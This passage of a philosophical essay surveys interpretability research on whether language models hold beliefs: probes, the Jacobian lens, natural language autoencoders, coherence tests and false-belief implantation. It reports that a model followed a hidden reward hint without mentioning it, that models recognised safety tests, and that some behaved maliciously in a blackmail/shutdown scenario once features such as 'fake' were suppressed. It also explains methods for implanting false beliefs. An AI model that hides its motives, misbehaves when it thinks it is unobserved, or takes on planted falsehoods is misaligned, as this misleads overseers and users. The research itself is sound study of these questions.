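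This meets the information principle, but the model might have represented the board without using it. To test for use, Li and colleagues paused the model mid-computation and adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They had to do this at several layers, because later layers also drew on information the researchers had left unchanged. Then they let the model finish and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 if the change had not affected its predictions. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have copied its answers from a game in its training data. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 if the change had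 had no effect.

An interpreter could now write "there is a black disc on e6" in the model's thought log and predict what it would do if she changed the entry. Chalmers says the model in effect has propositional attitudes about the board. If these are beliefs, they are very limited, since the model can do only one thing with them. Holists will point out that it represents nothing else about discs, colours or games. But the experiment shows that an interpreter can establish a lot when she knows every fact a system might represent and exactly what the system would do with each one.

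### "Black and white" or "mine and yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, rather than because the model stored the board in some complicated form, as the failure had suggested. They took the same model and trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, slightly more than the nonlinear probes, while their linear probes trained on the old labels reached 75% at best. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same result, with accuracy of up to 99.5%.

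A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

r = s × c

is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A white disc that stays on e6 for several moves keeps the same c, but its r changes sign every turn. If the model stores r, a linear probe can read it directly. To recover the colour, a probe has to calculate c = s × r, and a linear probe can only add, not multiply. A nonlinear probe can come close to multiplying, and so Li and colleagues were able to read the board accurately with labels that didn't match the model's own.

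The new labels also made the model easier to control. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer. The model made 0.10 errors per position with this method in their tests, compared with 0.12 with the older, more elaborate one. They also found that some components of the model attended only to earlier moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's, as expected if the model tracks "mine" and "yours".

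This result is relevant to Quine's argument that several interpretations always fit the evidence. The rules of Othello permit the same moves whether one describes the discs by colour or by owner, so an interpreter who saw only the model's moves could never tell which description it used. Internal evidence favours "mine and yours", but partly because that description makes the model's workings simpler, and Quine would ask why the simpler description must be the true one. The model also predicts the moves of both players and isn't on either side, so "belongs to whoever moves next" would be more accurate than "mine".

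Nanda and colleagues found that the model's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the model may also have learned a shortcut. Yet changing the board represented in its activations still changed its moves late in the game. An interpreter who says that the model chose a move because it took e6 to be black may therefore be giving only one of two causes.

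The Othello finding is not limited to one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board as well as how to play. Language is a harder case than Othello because nobody can list everything a chatbot might represent or say which labels it uses.

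### Turning activations into words

A probe finds only what researchers train it to find, and they usually need to know the right answers beforehand. Chalmers describes a partial remedy by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to tell which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But the researchers still had to decide in advance to look for names and countries.

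Sparse autoencoders, a more open-ended method, are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few units out of a very large number. Many of these units match recognisable concepts. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found one in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Another unit was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so a unit's label may describe what a model is doing rather than what it is thinking about.

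Two tools from 2026 produce words directly. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at a chosen layer into a ranked list of words. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. For every layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations would affect the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. The lens then scores every token:

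lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the list of activations, J is the averaged Jacobian for that layer, norm rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, each with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

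Another of their experiments shows why an interpreter needs to test separately, for each task, whether the model uses a representation. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" during both tasks, but the model used that representation only to answer the question. Its answer suggests that it believed the passage was in French after the swap, but its continuation suggests that it didn't. A thought log with a single entry for the language would be wrong about one of the two tasks.

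The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "spider", and not propositions. As a commenter points out in the discussion thread *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the lens identifies the variables that a model works with but reveals little about how the model computes them. It may also work badly on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with an older method, the logit lens, which doesn't correct for differences between layers. The older method did better at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 model and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the comparison is more a reason to check the lens on each new model than to reject the results on Claude.

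Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, V, receives a list of activations and describes it in words. The other, R, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces the average error:

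error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect.

The researchers tested one set of descriptions by editing them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, had R turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single token. The model then became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit changed only the word for what even numbers would bring, so it seems to have changed what the model took the rule to be. The model's representation of the rule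 is closer to a belief than "spider" is, because it concerns a whole proposition and led to the action expected of a model that wanted the reward.

The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Training rewards V for words that help R, whether or not they are true. V is also a language model, so its description is another interpretation that someone has to assess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text in front of the model, and claims about what the model was thinking may be wrong in different ways.

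### The search for a mark of truth

Even a perfect description of what an internal state is about does not show whether the model takes that content to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model says.

Some researchers think the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models. To learn whether a woman thinks rain is more likely than snow, an economist can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Its explanations may not help much either. A model that interviews job applicants could reject someone because of her race and give respectable reasons instead. However, researchers can read a model's activations and alter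 them precisely. Agents now give an interpreter more behaviour to study than models did in 2024, but their explanations can still be misleading.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is more like a belief the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Much of the work they discuss has looked for a "truth direction". A list of activations defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a truth direction is a line in that space along which true sentences lie towards one end and false ones towards the other.

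Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. The reasoning resembles the principle of charity, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, such as "Penguins can fly", and the probes were accurate on new sentences of the same sort. But none of these sentences were negated. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested such probes on sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

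The probes had evidently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. Adding negations to the training data is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can train a probe only on claims whose truth is settled, and most such claims are also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A probe that had learned to detect popular opinion could do very well on these claims and then mislead us about any question where popular opinion is wrong.

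Coherence requires the tag to respect logic and probability. For example, the model's credences in a sentence and its negation should satisfy

credence(p) + credence(not p) = 1

and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it has to be one or the other. Burns and colleagues trained probes in 2022 mainly to satisfy a requirement of this kind, and Herrmann and Levinstein found those probes fragile too. They blame the requirement for being too easy to meet. Being true in some imaginary world would satisfy it perfectly, so a coherent probe might be reading off the facts of a world that isn't ours.

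Uniformity requires the same internal tag for truth to work for cities, numbers and job applicants. If it does, researchers can train a probe where they know the answers and use it where they don't. The evidence was mixed. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different when the statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for our convenience. A model might keep track of truth in a piecemeal way that we would find hard to read. It would then in a sense have beliefs, but no single representation of them.

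The use criterion requires the model to rely on the tag. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false and altered its activations along their proposed truth direction, which changed the probabilities it gave to the answers "True" and "False". This is evidence that the model uses the tag, but only when it is judging whether statements are true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper. Such tests are hard to design in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both use the knowledge that a bridge is unsafe, but would tell the haulage firm different things.

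Later work offers an explanation for the trouble with negation. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have two truth directions. One is general, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form,

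activations = t g + t n d + everything else

where g is the general direction and d is the one that depends on negation. In affirmative sentences, truth shows up along g + d, so a probe trained only on these will learn to look there. In negated sentences, it shows up along g − d. The signal that the probe then picks up is

t (g + d) · (g − d) = t (|g|² − |d|²)

If the two directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance, much as in the penguin example. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can learn to read g alone. Bürger and colleagues found that g also worked for topics that were not in the training data.

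Probes have made progress on accuracy and uniformity since the first ones failed. Friedman and Duede still see no consensus on whether language models have beliefs, and they cite Goldstein and Levinstein's view that the evidence on whether models use what the probes find is unclear. They also think that a mind with an extra truth direction that it seldom used would be very different from ours. This is a bigger problem for comparisons between models and people than for the method, since the truth direction may have more to do with building sentences than with judging them.

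### Believing a claim or only accepting it

Friedman and Duede's main objection would apply even to a representation that met all four standards. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Suppose a transport manager believes that a bridge will carry 18 tonnes but assumes that it will carry only 12 when she plans a school bus route. She accepts the lower figure without believing it. That figure guides what she does and has to fit with the rest of her plan, and she may make similar assumptions about brakes, tyres and the weather. Acceptances can therefore come close to meeting standards meant for beliefs.

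Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change. The manager's figure of 12 tonnes is an acceptance because she would abandon the figure if the cargo were gravel. But when a probe is trained on a list of sentences marked true or false, the stakes never change, so its success can't show which of the two states it has found. Friedman and Duede doubt that present probing methods are fine-grained enough to distinguish them, and say that designing suitable training examples would itself be a research task.

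They conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in many different settings. They follow a 2017 article about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, which argues that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. In a more detailed example, weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and they change its frequency when a neighbour's field interferes. For a long time, researchers studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals were mostly a means of communication, and that prey produced narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

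Friedman and Duede would vary a language model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which kind of cutlery to use. Both the stated views and the choices often shifted after the models debated the subject or read about it. A probe trained on isolated sentences would not have revealed these shifts, which matter to anyone who relies on a chatbot through a long conversation.

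Behaviour can also mislead, especially when a model recognises that it is being tested. Friedman and Duede acknowledge this difficulty for their approach. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion about the scenario. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's description of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Gurnee and colleagues report that suppressing internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes made a model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. If a model recognises every setting as a test, adding more settings won't reveal how it would behave when it doesn't think it is being tested.

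Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model's true belief is unobservable, so they tested the descriptions by changing the situation in ways that should make the belief stronger or weaker and checking whether the descriptions changed too. Signs of suspicion became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. In ordinary coding sessions, these signs appeared in only 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing tests. Friedman and Duede recommend this kind of variation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an internal measurement as well as a behavioural one.

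The same combination could separate belief from acceptance. The haulage firm could change the cargo from gravel to schoolchildren without changing the bridge's inspection report, then change only the report. If the chatbot refuses to send the school bus across, its behaviour alone might not show whether it has lowered its credence that the bridge is safe or only cares more about a collapse. A truth probe that had already passed tests of use elsewhere could help to decide. If the probe's reading changed with the report but not with the cargo, while the chatbot's choice of road changed with both, the best explanation would be a stable belief about the bridge and a greater reluctance to risk children's lives. If the reading fell when only the cargo changed to schoolchildren, the probe would have found something more like an acceptance.

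## Testing whether a model's beliefs hang together

Mrs T could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she had lost almost everything that made this a belief about McKinley. If holism is right, an interpreter who finds one belief in a chatbot also has to check related beliefs. Researchers do this by measuring whether a model's credences fit together at a given time, and by implanting a false belief and seeing what else changes.

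For a model's credences to fit together, they have to obey a few rules, which philosophers call coherence norms. Two of them are that its credences in a claim and in the claim's denial should add up to 1, and that it should never be more confident of a claim than of something the claim entails. For example, a bridge that can carry 20 tonnes can also carry 10, so the model should not be more confident that the bridge can carry 20 tonnes than that it can carry 10.

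### Credence from the probability of "yes"

An interpreter must measure a model's credences before she can test whether they are coherent. The probability of a single token is usually a poor measure, since it may reflect a choice between words such as "safe" and "sound" rather than a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by using yes-or-no questions. They start with the probability the model assigns to "yes" immediately after "Is it the case that p?", and then correct it twice.

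Suppose p is the claim that a bridge will carry an 18-tonne lorry, and the model gives these probabilities to its possible replies:

- "yes": 0.50
- other ways of agreeing, such as "yeah" or "indeed": 0.10
- "no" and other ways of disagreeing: 0.15
- anything else, such as saying that it can't judge bridges: 0.25

The 0.50 is too low to be the credence, because the model might also agree in other words. Adding those gives 0.60, which is still too low, because a quarter of the probability is on replies that neither agree nor disagree. Hofweber and colleagues leave these replies out:

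credence(p) = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8

They don't count "I am quite sure that it will" as agreement, although it plainly is. They want to compare how sure a model says it is with how strongly it believes something, and counting such replies would mix the two.

This definition doesn't guarantee that the credences are coherent. If the interpreter asks whether the bridge will not carry the lorry, the same calculation might give 0.4. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, since a believer can fail to be coherent. But a model that tends to agree with whatever people suggest would also get high credences in both a claim and its denial, and the definition doesn't distinguish that tendency from a real conflict of beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues say that they measure only "revealed belief", and that the method won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

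### Which models ought to be coherent

Suppose the model does have a credence of 0.8 that the bridge will carry the lorry and 0.4 that it won't. The first justifies paying up to 0.80 for a ticket that returns 1 if the bridge holds, and the second justifies paying up to 0.40 for a ticket that returns 1 if it doesn't. So anyone with both credences should be willing to pay 1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer loses 0.20 whether or not the bridge holds. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

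A chatbot has no money to lose, and Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on an argument about accuracy by the philosopher James Joyce. It scores credences by their distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

inaccuracy = (truth of p − credence in p)² + (truth of not-p − credence in not-p)²

Credences of 0.8 that the bridge will hold and 0.4 that it will fail have a total squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 if it holds and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 if it fails. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have errors of 0.18 and 0.98, so they are closer to the truth either way. Joyce showed in 1998 that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens.

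The argument applies only to something that aims at the truth, and Hofweber and colleagues think that some language models don't. A false belief is defective, but you can falsely imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake. A base model's internal states work as they should if they help to predict text. Much of that text contradicts other parts of it, so a base model that assigns more than 0.5 to both a claim and its denial may have learned its data well. They conclude that such a model isn't irrational, because coherence norms don't apply to it, and that its states aren't beliefs.

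Hofweber and colleagues think posttraining can change this. If people reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, so truth becomes part of those states' function. Coherence norms then apply to the model as they do to us. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect. One difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

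For Davidson and Lewis, by contrast, an interpreter has to find a fair amount of coherence in anything before she can attribute beliefs to it, whatever it was trained for. This disagreement has little effect on which models to test, because almost all chatbots have been through posttraining, but it does affect what a failed test means. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a contradiction could show either that the model has failed to be rational or that it has learned successfully from inconsistent text. To tell these apart, they suggest training new models on text whose inconsistency the researchers control. They report that in a first experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of inconsistency in its data.

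### Betting against current models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turned the betting argument into a measure of incoherence. They rely on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that credences are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Their measure is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. If a model has credences of 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation, the bettor would sell it half of each ticket, collect 0.60 and pay out 0.50, for a profit of 0.10. The profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, 0.7 and 0.3, which each differ from the model's by 0.10.

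In one test, 15 models received a stock's returns over the last 60 trading days and estimated how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They answered 14 questions about each stock, each in a separate session so that they couldn't fit later answers to earlier ones. One model gave a probability of 0.40 to a small fall and 0.38 to a small rise, but 0.82 to one or the other.

The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Several much more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to make better forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

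The researchers also varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became less coherent when they added that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that a phone battery was at 70%, and much less coherent when they added that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%". Some irrelevant remarks raised incoherence about tenfold. But almost all of the incoherence disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions in a single query.

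This last result shows that the model can produce consistent forecasts when given all the questions at once, but not that it had coherent credences beforehand. A person who has never thought about next week's weather might also make up consistent forecasts if she saw all the questions together. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

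In a test of seven models available in autumn 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that simple checks no longer reveal much. When a model gave probabilities to all the possible answers to a question, they nearly always added up to about 1. The harder cases depended on something that the model had to infer. In one, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. It has to say how likely the plant is to close, how likely a certain newspaper, the Gazette, is to be a careful source, and how likely the plant is to close if the Gazette is careful or if it is careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

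0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

That is, there is a 25.8% chance that the Gazette is careful, in which case the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing, and a 74.2% chance that it is careless, in which case the plant's chance of closing is 37.4%. Potash asked for each number separately and compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the answer implied by its other numbers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap averaged less than two percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, the average gap was equivalent to about nine points for a claim near even odds.

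Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which helps in deciding when to dismiss an odd answer as a slip. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps changed with the wording and mostly averaged out, so an interpreter could treat them largely as noise. Much of Gemini's gap stayed the same in every wording, which is better evidence that its credences really conflicted. The sample was small, with 83 comparisons for each model. In all seven models, answers with large gaps were also less accurate, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth.

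The best current models are therefore close to coherent in these tests, and Schwitzgebel's examples from early 2025, such as the model that contradicted itself about the periodic table, are a poor guide to them. But the questions in both studies were about things the models had just read about, such as an invented newspaper or an unnamed stock. Some of the questions only required arithmetic, since the text gave every number the model needed. Good results on such questions show that a model can work out consistent credences on request, but they are weaker evidence about its standing beliefs.

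### Beliefs that survive other beliefs

Two equally strong beliefs can differ in how easily other information would overturn them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile, though its credence in that belief alone doesn't show this. They measure the difference as follows:

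stability(P) = the share of claims x for which credence(P given x) > t

Here x stands for each of the other claims that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the model's lowest credence in any claim it believes. The researchers estimated all these credences with probes. To get the credence in P given x, they applied a probe to the model's activations for the sentence "Given x, P."

The researchers tested 12 models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, typically surviving 88% of the other claims, compared with 71% for medicines and 74% for words. A belief's credence explained less than half of the variation in its stability. They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation, comparing beliefs with similar credences. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more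 on average.

The probe might be responding to something in the sentence other than the model's conditional credence, such as how closely two claims are related. The link with behaviour under challenge makes the measure more credible, because the probes had no access to those conversations. The link also supports holism's practical advice, since Dies and colleagues could use a belief's relations to other claims to predict something about how a model would defend it that they couldn't predict from the belief's strength.

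### Implanting a false belief

Stability is an estimate of what would happen if a model took on new information. Researchers can also give a model a new belief and see what happens. Hofweber and colleagues argue that changing a model from outside isn't a rational process for the model, unlike learning from evidence, which is rational for us. But they think that if coherence norms apply to a model, those norms apply to the state it ends up in, however it got there.

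Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured what they call belief depth. An implanted belief is deep if the model uses it in other contexts (generality), keeps it when someone challenges it (robustness), and represents it internally much as it represents ordinary knowledge. The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

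- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law.

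For each claim, the researchers had a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They tried three ways of implanting the claim. The simplest was prompting. A Claude model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. They also edited the model's weights directly, using a technique that replaces one association with another, such as changing the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Finally, they used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on machine-written documents that all presuppose the claim. They generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents for each claim, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

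The researchers tested generality with tasks where the false claim was relevant but wasn't asked about. For the claim about cakes, the model might write code for a smart oven, advise a commercial bakery on safety, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers. Prompting and synthetic document finetuning both did well, though less well on egregious claims. Direct editing mostly failed. It sometimes changed one consequence of a claim without changing the others, as a holist would expect from a method that alters one association at a time.

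Prompting failed the robustness tests. When researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, the prompted models often gave up the claim. One model, whose prompt said that Kansas voters passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, correctly answered under this pressure that they had rejected it. A model finetuned on synthetic documents containing the same falsehood still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Finetuned models also kept most of their implanted beliefs through a four-turn debate with another model, and often tried to persuade it. Their beliefs in egregious claims were less robust.

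More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. Its position rarely changed during this reasoning. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

The probe results depended on how the researchers trained the probes. Ordinary truth probes classified most claims implanted by prompting or synthetic documents as true, and the real facts as false. The exceptions were the most egregious implanted claims. The prompted models therefore passed this test, even though they abandoned the claims under pressure. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller Llama model, and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from true statements. These probes caught most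 of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events after the end of the training data and three of the five false claims about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues say that a probe that picks out an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that wording.

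Two further experiments show why the synthetic documents worked. When asked directly, models trained on paraphrases of a single description gave the false answer about as reliably as models trained on varied documents. But the models trained on varied documents were much better at applying the claim elsewhere. So a model can learn to repeat a claim without connecting it to much else, and an interpreter who asks only direct questions can't tell whether it has made those connections. It mattered less whether the documents seemed trustworthy. Even when the researchers added a notice to each document saying its contents were false, the model learned all but the egregious claims.

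The most revealing case was a model finetuned on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Under such a law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth, when in fact it falls to a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it marked the law as false. An inverse-cube law conflicts with much of the physics the model had learned, and finetuning had evidently not removed what it needed to recognise the mistake.

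### A model that believes what its prompt says

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims on topics from astronomy to video games, along with documents that presupposed each one. They trained models on the documents, each preceded by its claim in a tag labelled as containing facts. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the models questions.

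An ordinary model often goes along with a claim in its prompt but cites the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger counted this as a failure. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. For example, one model had a tag saying Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, it "remembered" this date in its reasoning, took the current year to be 2023, and answered 28.

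On simple questions about claims it hadn't seen in training, the small model Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

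These beliefs were shallower than those from training on a single claim. The model more often mentioned its prompt during practical tasks, and it more often gave way when a user twice insisted that reliable sources said the opposite. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, training raised the share of responses that acted on the claim to about 0.9. But at most 0.2 did so without mentioning the prompt, so the larger model had mostly learned to follow the tag.

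Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for acting on the claim without saying where it came from. Its belief rate rose, on some tests nearly to that of models trained on a single claim. But the researchers warn that they had trained the model on the same behavior they were measuring, so it could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. They therefore checked its activations with the Jacobian lens, which showed words such as "false" and "wrong" about as rarely for a false claim in the tag as for a true one. This is useful evidence because the reward didn't depend on activations, though a model might represent a claim as false in a way the lens doesn't detect.

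They also found that the older method, training a model on a single false claim, made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. The model that took its claims from the prompt kept most of this ability. So training a model to believe one falsehood can disturb its beliefs about unrelated things.

### Belief, or behaviour like that of ordinary knowledge

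Both implantation studies use "belief" in a limited sense. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues measure how closely an implanted claim resembles what the model learned in pretraining, so their results are comparisons. If Llama ordinarily believes that cakes bake at 350°F, there is a good case that the finetuned version believes they bake at 450°F, but if a language model's ordinary knowledge isn't belief, implanted knowledge isn't either, however deep it goes. An interpretivist will find the comparison with ordinary knowledge sufficient, provided that beliefs best explain how the model uses that knowledge. A representationalist will give more weight to the internal evidence, which was more mixed.

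The comparisons can still rule out some alternatives, such as pretence. Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it gave the false answer to most ordinary questions. When they invented situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often for subtle falsehoods and false versions of past events, while the finetuned model largely kept giving it. This is close to the test that separates belief from acceptance, because the stakes changed while the evidence stayed the same. For these two kinds of claim, the result is good evidence that the finetuned model wasn't merely treating the claim as true for the sake of the conversation.

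Robustness is harder to interpret, because a good believer changes her mind when the evidence warrants it. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the finetuned models often replied that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding" and kept the claim anyway. This is closer to how the Azande protected their oracles than to well-founded knowledge. The same models gave up the claims much more readily when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search that returned a false account persuaded an unmodified model of most of the falsehoods about as easily. So in this test the implanted claims behaved like the model's ordinary knowledge, and that knowledge yielded to search results more easily than most people's firm beliefs would.

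Ordinary knowledge may also be a low standard of connectedness, because a model can learn some facts in only one direction. It's also unclear what to say when the tests disagree, as they do in the gravity case. By Schwitzgebel's conditions, the model doesn't believe* the inverse-cube law, because it denies the law when it has to criticise a text. Lewis's cautious option would be to attribute neither the false law nor the true one. Stich would ask what the attribution is for. An engineer who wants the model to calculate an orbit should treat it as believing the false law, but an editor who wants it to check a physics textbook needn't. Each can predict what the model will do, but neither has found a single belief about gravity that explains both behaviours.

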